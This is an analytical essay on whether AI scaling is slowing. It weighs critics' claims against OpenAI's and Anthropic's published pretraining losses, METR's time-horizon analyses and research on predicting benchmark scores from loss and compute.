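Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has made the missing-ingredient argument since at least March 2022, when he published "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He wrote that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that the scaling laws were observations that might not hold forever. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) used xAI's Grok 3 as an example. Grok 3 had 15 times the compute of Grok 2, according to Elon Musk, but it gave Marcus a description of an earthquake in Montana that never happened and couldn't label the parts of a bicycle. Marcus infers that unreliability doesn't come from a lack of scale, and that "we will likely need genuinely new ideas".

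Examples like these show that scale had not eliminated errors by early 2025. Whether they support the inference that returns are flattening depends on whether errors were becoming rarer, which the examples can't establish.

In May 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that would take a human engineer about 16 hours, using a 50% success rate as the threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that "a graph that demands only 50% success does not address reliable performance".

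Ord has used a simple model in which an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about five hours, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. So Marcus is right that we can infer little from a 16-hour figure about whether anyone could leave the agent unsupervised for a day.

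On the same assumption, however, a longer time horizon means better reliability on a given task. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of all one-hour tasks, and one with a 16-hour horizon completes about 96%. The real relationship is less simple. Ord cites a later analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. Its estimates of the 99% horizon differ from METR's by a factor of 20, and the data provide very little evidence about which tasks agents can complete that reliably.

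Marcus also disputes the cause of the improvement. He thinks much of it probably came from symbolic tools, meaning conventional software such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work. He counts this as a success for his own approach, which combines such tools with neural networks. His explanation is plausible for coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, but he offers no measurement. One test would be to compare an older model with a newer one, first with the same tools and then without them. If the newer model remained far ahead with equal tools, most of the improvement would have come from changes to the model itself, though those changes could be better training rather than greater size.

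Yann LeCun argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because they learn from text. Text contains what people thought worth writing down, while animals and small children learn how objects behave by watching them and acting on them. He thinks researchers should build systems that learn to predict the physical world from video and other sensory data. In 2022, when he was Meta's AI chief, he was among those who ridiculed Marcus. "Not only is AI not 'hitting a wall'", he wrote, but cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. This is consistent with his criticism of language models, because he was defending deep learning, which his own approach also uses. A system trained on video might need as much compute as a language model, or more.

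The natural reply to LeCun is that text carries traces of whatever produced it, but those traces may not be detailed enough to teach a robot to fold laundry. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less by 2030 than the digital parts. LeCun would predict the same, but the report's reasons include the years that drug approval takes, so slow physical progress would not by itself confirm his view.

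Ilya Sutskever is closer to the AI labs than Marcus or LeCun. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that another age of research was beginning. Dubach quotes him in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* as saying, "We need to go back to the age of research". Sutskever predicted that scaling models another hundredfold would make a difference but not transform what they can do. GPT-4 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-3, so he expects a slightly larger increase to matter much less now.

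Sutskever doesn't conclude that laboratories should stop using large amounts of compute. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, quotes his earlier remark that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". On this view, the next large increase in compute is worthwhile only after researchers find a better method. He has a commercial interest in this view, but he also contributed more to the success of scaling than almost anyone else who now doubts it.

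### How the predictions have fared

People on both sides have made predictions that can be checked against events up to late 2026. Some of these predictions are only about pretraining, so gains from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or tools do not refute them.

| Prediction | Only about pretraining? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Yes, by his account | Wrong if he meant soon, since GPT-4 followed; otherwise undated |
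| Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, May 2022: "It's all about scale now!" | Mostly | Too simple, since laboratories came to rely on other methods too |
| Lohn, December 2023: growth in training compute is slowing | No, about spending | Doubtful |
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | No | Missed |
| Sutskever, November 2025: another hundredfold will not transform models | Mostly | Too early to test |
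| Ord, February 2026: "appreciable slowing in 2027+" | No, about all compute scaling | Not yet due |

Marcus says the METR result doesn't count against his 2022 article, because the article was about the limits of pure scaling. This is fair, since the models of 2026 combine pretraining with several other methods. GPT-4, which appeared a year after the article, is harder for him to set aside. Even Ord, who is no enthusiast for scaling, calls its improvement over GPT-3 "very perceptible". GPT-3 had also prompted a false alarm in 2020, when, as Gwern recalls, many people dismissed it as disappointing because its gains on benchmarks were only moderate.

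Marcus's more recent claim is easier to refute. In May 2026 he wrote that hallucinations and accurate reasoning about the world may not be "amenable to current approaches", which include reinforcement learning and long reasoning. A large fall in errors would therefore count against it, even if pretraining contributed nothing to the improvement.

Lohn based his claim about slowing growth on the training compute of record-setting models, which fitted a line with a bend in it much better than a straight one. He took this as an early sign that diminishing returns were discouraging developers. But Epoch AI estimates, in figures updated in November 2026, that the compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. An average over six years could hide a later slowdown, and Lohn was comparing with the even faster growth of the 2010s. Still, fivefold growth is hard to reconcile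 with developers becoming less willing to train larger models.

At that rate a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years, so Sutskever's prediction from November 2025 can't have been properly tested yet. His claim a year earlier that the gains from pretraining had plateaued looks weaker. In December 2024, Narayanan and his co-authors called it premature to declare model scaling dead, and OpenAI says its models' loss fell faster in 2026. Research contributed to that as well as compute, so Sutskever could still be right that new methods now matter more.

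Musk's deadline passed without a model smarter than every human. In May 2026, Mythos still failed about half of METR's 16-hour software tasks, which a competent engineer can finish. The missed deadline shows that Musk's timing was wrong, but it is weak evidence about whether scaling can eventually produce such a model.

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) explain why so few of these disputes end. They argue that the claim that error falls as a power law of compute is falsifiable, but that the stronger claim, that new cognitive abilities emerge as error falls, isn't, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Critics who say that something is missing, without naming a task that models will keep failing, have the same problem. Marcus has made at least one testable prediction, that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%,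 on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that an AI system can complete.

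## Has pretraining stopped improving?

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, but Sutskever said publicly in the same month that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Outsiders couldn't check these claims, because laboratories almost never publish the loss of their large models.

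OpenAI published its pretraining losses on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Both companies' base models have kept improving, but OpenAI's improved very little between early 2023 and late 2025. Its loss then began to fall several times faster than before. People disagree about why, and about how much of the change is real.

### GPT-4.5 and the missing larger runs

In February 2025, OpenAI released Orion, its largest model so far, as GPT-4.5. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. On competition mathematics, it scored far below o3-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length. In *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*, Lee (2025) described GPT-4.5 as GPT-5 under another name and said it demonstrated both the power and the limits of pretrained models.

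A disappointing product could mean that the larger run lowered the loss less than the scaling laws predicted, or that the loss fell as predicted but customers noticed little difference. Without the loss figures, nobody outside OpenAI could tell which.

OpenAI also had reasons not to try an even larger run soon afterwards, since it was short of chips and could improve its models at lower cost by training them to reason. Those reasons explain why larger models didn't appear, but they aren't evidence of how good such models would have been.

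### The losses OpenAI published

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested them all on the same held-out sample of its own code. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses are much lower than Chinchilla's loss of about 1.97 and can't be compared with it.

OpenAI gives the approximate losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports those for the 2024 and 2025 models, and the two lowest come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column converts each loss into the geometric average of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

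| Base model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| MAI-2 (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Microsoft measured MAI-2 on OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's permission. In a statement that Zvi quotes, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says the scores are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). He puts MAI-2 in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026. So Microsoft can now train base models about as good as OpenAI's recent ones.

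As Zvi points out, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pretraining loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Part of the flat stretch probably reflects what OpenAI chose to build rather than a failure of pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, as one would expect if OpenAI trained o1 to reason on top of GPT-4o or a very similar model. If so, some of the points on the plateau come from the same base model, and comparing them can't show whether a new pretraining run would have done better.

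GPT-4o was also far cheaper to use than GPT-4. Even if much of the price difference came from better hardware or lower margins, OpenAI had evidently learned to reach the same loss at a much lower cost. It used this progress in pretraining to cut the price of a model as good as GPT-4, and a graph of loss does not show that kind of progress.

GPT-4.5 is the only model on the plateau that tests whether a larger training run helped. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training compute, but outside estimates put it at about ten times GPT-4's. Under the original Chinchilla exponents, that increase should have removed about 30% of the reducible loss. The loss fell by 0.034, from 0.91 to 0.876. If that was 30% of GPT-4's reducible loss, then its reducible loss was about 0.11 and the irreducible loss is about 0.80. But OpenAI's later models have gone well below 0.80, so the irreducible loss can't be that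 high.

On these figures, GPT-4.5 improved less than the scaling law predicted, which is consistent with the 2024 reports. But the calculation uses an exponent that DeepMind measured on general text, and it assumes that GPT-4's and GPT-4.5's scores are comparable, which they may not be.

### How sharp the bend is

Two days after OpenAI published its losses, METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which plots each model's loss against its release date and fits two connected straight lines. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model.

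The ratio of 7.1 is uncertain because METR had only about a dozen models and less than a year of data after the break. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly four to ten times. The earlier line also averages over two very different periods. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, then by only about 0.008 over the next two years, comparing GPT-4 with o3. OpenAI had therefore managed a rapid fall before, and METR's ratio compares 2026 with an average that includes the slow period and is lower because of it.

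Release dates can also distort the graph. A company may hold a base model for months before releasing anything built on it, and the delay can vary. If several improved models come out close together after long waits, the graph shows a faster fall than the researchers achieved.

Anthropic's losses provide a second case. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published them in reply to Pachocki. This is Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic measured the losses on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. 机器之心 lists these values:

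| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

机器之心's figures show a much gentler change in Anthropic's curve than in OpenAI's, although it describes Anthropic's as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by another 0.013 in the roughly five months from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. That is about 0.031 a year, or roughly one and a half times as fast. If the unreleased model is included, the loss has fallen by about 0.043 a year since April, roughly double the earlier rate. METR's fit for OpenAI used only released models,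 and on that basis Anthropic's curve has bent only slightly.

Anthropic's models plateaued too, but only across three Sonnet models released within eight months. Sonnet is the company's mid-sized line, so part of the later drop reflects a decision to release a larger model. Overall, pretraining at Anthropic seems to have improved fairly steadily throughout the period in which it was supposed to have stopped improving. Steady improvement is more impressive than it may sound, because as the loss gets closer to its floor, each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute, or more improvement in methods, than the last.

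### Whether the test could have produced the bend

Zvi reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company took its measurements. Zvi doubts this but thinks it is possible.

OpenAI's test could mislead most seriously if the training data changed, because the test consists entirely of code. Newer models trained on a larger share of code would predict code better without necessarily predicting anything else better. Laboratories had a strong motive to make this change, since coding assistants became one of their main products. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced the same difficulty when they combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. They decided they couldn't compare models trained on different data by their loss on one fixed dataset, so they used ten fairly easy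 benchmarks instead.

The objection can go too far, however. In their small runs, better data saved about three times as much compute as better model design did. Choosing better training data is one of the main ways to improve pretraining, so a fall in loss that comes from data is a real improvement, and it is misleading only to the extent that the benefit is limited to code.

According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki concedes that code is a poor proxy for the general ability of much older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. That makes the early part of the series harder to interpret, but it doesn't show whether the mix of data changed in 2026. OpenAI could settle that question by publishing the same models' losses on text unrelated to programming.

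Microsoft's MAI-2 is some evidence against a narrower explanation, that OpenAI's newer models do well because they trained on material resembling the company's private code. MAI-2 reached 0.819, so unless Microsoft also trained on such material, a model can achieve most of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra without it. But MAI-2 can't rule out the broader explanation, that the newer models do well because they trained on a lot of code, since Microsoft may have done the same.

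A change of tokenizer could also have distorted the graph. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI moved to one of about 200,000 with GPT-4o. With a larger vocabulary, each token usually covers more characters. The model then has more to predict per token, so its loss per token goes up even if it compresses the text equally well. Zvi notes a concern that the series may not correct for this.

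If each new token covers 5% more of OpenAI's code than an old one, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is equivalent to about 0.96 on the new scale. GPT-4o, at 0.904, would then be a clear improvement on GPT-4, where the graph shows almost none. GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 would be 0.08. If that is 30% of the reducible loss, the irreducible loss would be about 0.69, which is low enough to be consistent with every later model. The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows that a small correction could remove the apparent failure of GPT-4.5.

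The tokenizer can't explain the fall in 2026, though, because it changed two years earlier. The change could only have made the years before look worse than they were. Suleyman suggests that laboratories report bits per byte in future, which divides the total loss by the amount of text and removes the problem.

The small size of the test set, which OpenAI acknowledges, is a weaker explanation. Every model was tested on the same tokens, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would affect them all similarly. Random error might shift one model's result slightly, but it is unlikely to produce a steady fall across several models in a row.

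Kaplan points out that changing how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining can also make a model's loss look worse without harming the finished product. Differences of a few thousandths, like those between GPT-4o and o3, may therefore mean nothing. The 0.115 fall in loss from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra is much harder to explain this way.

The best argument that OpenAI's speed-up is an artefact is still that its mix of training data may have changed. Such a change might explain some of the speed-up, though nobody outside the company can say how much. But it is a poor reason to think that pretraining has stopped improving, since Anthropic's loss has also kept falling on a different test.

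### How much compute the fall is worth

Suppose the fall in loss at OpenAI is entirely real. To judge how large an advance it is, we would like to know how much extra compute would have produced the same fall with unchanged methods. We can't work this out from the loss alone, because it also depends on the irreducible loss, and Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know what that is for its code.

Take the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to the 0.76 of GPT-6.2 Astra. If the irreducible loss is 0.6, the reducible part went from 0.31 to 0.16, so GPT-4 had 1.94 times as much left to remove. With the rounded exponents of the original Chinchilla formula, reducible loss shrinks as compute to the power −0.1535. Raising 1.94 to the power 1/0.1535 gives about 74. Other assumptions about the floor give very different results:

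| Assumed irreducible loss | Equivalent increase in compute, original fit | Equivalent increase in compute, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 19 times | 13 times |
| 0.6 | 74 times | 41 times |
| 0.7 | about 3,500 times | about 1,100 times |

The same measurement could therefore represent a modest increase in compute or one larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The floor must be below 0.732, because OpenAI's unreleased model has already reached that level. Pachocki expects models to enter the 0.68 to 0.7 range, so he must think the floor is lower still. It can't be zero, because programmers choose names and write comments that nobody could predict with certainty. That leaves a wide range, and its most extreme values depend heavily on an exponent that may not apply to code.

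These figures are also compute equivalents, so OpenAI may not have used that much more compute. A better dataset or model design could have produced the same fall without extra chips.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the loss should fall in an ordinary year. On the estimates Ord uses, a year's growth in training compute and improvement in methods are together equivalent to using 12 times the compute, which should remove about 32% of the reducible loss. Starting from 0.91, the loss would fall by about 0.13 in a year if the floor is 0.5, or by about 0.10 if it is 0.6.

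METR's figure for 2026, 0.156, is not far above this, but its figure for the years before, 0.022, is far below. So the plateau seems to need explaining at least as much as the speed-up. A plateau like this would appear if companies used their chips for reasoning and their better methods to make cheaper models, and a rapid fall would follow once they turned back to larger or better base models.

### More compute, a backlog of research, or help from AI

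OpenAI attributes the speed-up mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

The argument for compute is that OpenAI was short of chips in 2025 and less so afterwards. Data-centre campuses that could supply about a gigawatt to a single AI company, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, were due to be finished in 2026. The timing roughly fits, though the models released in February would have trained before most of that capacity was available.

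Anthropic's figures are evidence that larger training runs are not the only cause of lower loss. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 70 times the compute of GPT-3, it took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of these Claude models took less than five times as much. Kaplan attributes this to very fast progress in algorithms. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it. A lab with more chips can therefore lower its loss by running more experiments, without making the final training run much larger.

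Another explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of pretraining improvements. gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud then appeared in about March 2026, almost exactly where METR's line bends. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used spare compute for a few larger runs, some of which may have overlapped. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave enough time for these runs, since outsiders estimate that the largest take three or four months.

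gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. The account has a lot in its favour. It explains the plateau and the speed-up together, and it explains why Anthropic, which had no comparable two-year failure, shows no comparable bend. It depends partly on a company president's description of his own product, however, and "research coming to fruition" is vague enough to fit almost any improvement.

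The most consequential explanation is that AI systems are speeding up AI research. Better models would then help to build still better ones, and the fall in loss could keep accelerating. OpenAI says that its latest models had meaningful design input from AI, so this has probably contributed. But it is unlikely to have caused the bend in February. Models released then had to be trained first, so their researchers made most of the important decisions in 2025, with help from weaker models. Anthropic also uses its own models in research, yet the losses of its released models show only a slight bend.

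Compute and the backlog together seem the most likely explanation for the start of the speed-up, and a shift towards code may make it look larger. AI assistance becomes more plausible as a cause for the models finished later in the year.

The explanations differ more about what should happen next. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly, once it has used up its accumulated research and spare chips. If AI is doing a growing share of the work, the loss should keep falling at least as fast, even without an unusual increase in compute. So far there is no sign of a slowdown. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about ten weeks of progress at the pace METR measured, and a laboratory's best internal model is often at least that far ahead of its best public one.

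## Does a lower loss still buy more capable models?

OpenAI's lowest-loss models are also its most capable, as people who favour scaling would expect. But a model's capabilities also depend on how its developers train it after pretraining. One analysis from November 2026 suggests that about half of the recent progress in openly published models would have happened even if their base models had stopped improving.

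### How loss and usefulness come apart

Loss is an average over tokens, so the same fall can come from very different improvements. Suppose a model's loss drops by 0.03, about as much as it did between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The model might now give every correct token a 3% higher probability, such as 41% instead of 40%, which nobody would notice. Or it might predict 99 tokens in 100 as well as before, but raise the probability of the other correct token from 5% to nearly 100%. If that token is the step that makes a proof work, the model has learned something important.

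A high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak, either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z zero probability, so the first Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. Nobody would build this model by accident, but chain-of-thought reasoning is a real example of ability that the loss doesn't measure.

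### Pachocki's levels

Pachocki, who credits most new abilities to progress on loss, matches them to levels on OpenAI's private test set of code:

| Approximate loss | What appeared, by Pachocki's account |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models |
| Below 0.80 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
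| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which he expects but can't name |

The mathematical results are his best evidence, because OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. In a passage Zvi quotes, Pachocki says the breakthroughs began once the company upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Answers to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about then appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

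OpenAI may reach the next level soon. Its unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November 2026. At the pace METR measured for that year, the company would reach 0.70 after about two and a half more months and 0.68 after about four.

These levels apply only to OpenAI's test and tokenizer, so Anthropic's much lower figures don't mean that its models have already passed 0.68. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word.

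Loss and ability could have improved together without one causing the other. OpenAI could test this by taking base models with losses of 0.91, 0.82 and 0.76, giving them all the same reasoning training and tools, and setting them the same open problems. If only the model with the lowest loss solved any, better pretraining was necessary. If the model with the highest loss did nearly as well, most of the improvement came from post-training.

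Even that experiment wouldn't show that the loss itself mattered, since training on more mathematics and code might both lower a model's loss and improve its mathematical ability. A further test would compare models that reached the same loss in different ways, one through more compute and another through better data. Microsoft's MAI-2 and the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol would be a natural pair because they have similar losses on the same test. If loss is what matters, they should have similar abilities after the same post-training.

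Past models show that a low loss isn't enough. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of any OpenAI model until then, yet the much smaller o3-mini beat it at mathematics. Pachocki could answer that GPT-4.5 had abilities that OpenAI never brought out with reasoning training. This is plausible, but it makes his view harder to refute, because anyone can explain a disappointing model the same way.

A successful prediction would be more convincing than a pattern found afterwards, but Pachocki writes of the next abilities, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Almost any impressive result from a model at a loss of 0.69 would then seem to confirm his forecast. OpenAI could make the forecast testable by naming beforehand a few tasks that its models should fail at a loss of 0.73 and complete at 0.69.

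### Predicting benchmark scores

Researchers have tried for years to predict test scores as reliably as they predict loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason this is hard, by tracing the calculation from loss to score for five families of small models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

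Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The scoring program then compares this with the probabilities of the listed wrong answers, and marks the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the comparison with the wrong answers, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of them, and marking each question right or wrong weakened the link further.

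Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 4% to 8%, and that of a tempting wrong answer from 3% to 10%. Its loss on the question falls, but it now picks the wrong answer. To predict the score, researchers would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

Much of this noise cancels out over many questions, and later work was more encouraging. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left loss out and fitted accuracy directly to the training budget:

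−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is training compute, and A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks.

For example, if ten times the compute halves −log Q on an invented benchmark, each tenfold increase replaces the accuracy with its square root, so successive models score 0.4%, 6%, 25%, 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. These scores all follow one smooth formula, but a reader might mistake the first three alone for a sudden new ability, or the last three for diminishing returns.

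The Apple team fitted the formula on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss was less accurate, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

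This is a much better record than that of Lourie, Hu and Cho, who found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They reanalysed data from existing studies, while Krajewski's team controlled the model design and training data, which probably explains much of the difference. A laboratory planning its next model has some of the same control, but it usually wants to change the data and design too.

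The Apple result also covers a narrow range. The largest run used about an eighth of GPT-3's compute, and the predictions extended to less than ten times the compute used to fit the curves. The team excluded scores less than five points above chance from the fits because they were too noisy. The formula can extend a curve that has already started to rise, but it can't predict when a model will first do something smaller models can't do at all. Pachocki's forecast is about abilities of that kind.

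### Progress at a fixed loss

The Apple models had only been pretrained, so their scores don't show how much post-training adds. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) estimated this from 19 reasoning models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, so Ivanov could measure the loss of their base models himself.

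Ivanov measured models' loss on text newer than any of their training data and corrected for their different tokenizers. He then fitted a formula that uses only the base model's loss and the finished model's release date to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. These two variables accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

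At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%). Ivanov wrote the analysis because this ratio matters for proposals to cap loss.

The rest of the gain came with lower loss, so better base models seem worth having. But the release date is a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning, better post-training data and copying from stronger models. Laboratories often improve pretraining and post-training together, and 19 models are too few to separate the effects cleanly. When Ivanov looked only at models from one laboratory, the estimate could change considerably, though it stayed within the margins of error.

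The estimate was nearly the same whether he measured loss on web pages, code or a mixture of other text. That weakens the objection to OpenAI's all-code test, though OpenAI may have changed its training data more than these developers did.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Ivanov's data can't settle this, because the base models in his sample were still improving. OpenAI's history is the closest thing to a test. Its models improved enormously during the long plateau in loss, but the mathematical breakthroughs came only after the loss started falling again. Post-training can clearly improve the capabilities of an unchanged base model a great deal, but it is unclear how long that can continue.

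### Small gains over many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests can hide large improvements. If a task has n steps, every step must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. The number of steps at which the odds are even is therefore ln 0.5 / ln p:

| Reliability per step | Steps with even odds of success |
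|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a short test, but it lets a model handle tasks ten times as long. For a customer whose task takes 500 steps, the first model would be useless and the second fairly good.

This explains why a small gain can be valuable, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to get it. The length of task a model can manage grows only in proportion as its error rate falls, and going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy means removing nine errors in ten. If errors fell in proportion to reducible loss, ten times the compute would remove about a third of them and make manageable tasks only 1.5 times longer. METR's original trend, in which the length doubled every four months, was far steeper. So either the errors that ruin long tasks fall much faster than loss does, or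 most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, tools and other methods.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is often wrong. An agent that notices a failed test and repairs its code doesn't need every step to succeed, so it can manage longer tasks than the formula implies. But errors can also make later errors more likely. When Sinha's team gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, leaving them only to carry out the steps, the models still became less accurate as the task went on, partly because they saw their own earlier mistakes. Larger models alone didn't solve this effect, but letting models reason before each answer reduced it.

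Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and succeeds at 98% of steps on the other half. Its average reliability is 99%, and the formula would give it a 0.1% chance of finishing 693 steps. In fact it finishes half of all 693-step tasks, because it completes every easy one. Making it slightly more reliable on the hard half would hardly change the share it finishes.

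### Benchmarks and real work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

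METR's trend has held up fairly well when outsiders have checked it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doublings aren't all equally hard, however. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The early growth thus looks less impressive than it does on METR's graph, and the later growth looks more impressive.

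In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the benchmarks are badly misleading about ordinary work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI agents inside their own companies, he finds that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. The 16-minute figure is higher than OpenAI's own because Naam allowed for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

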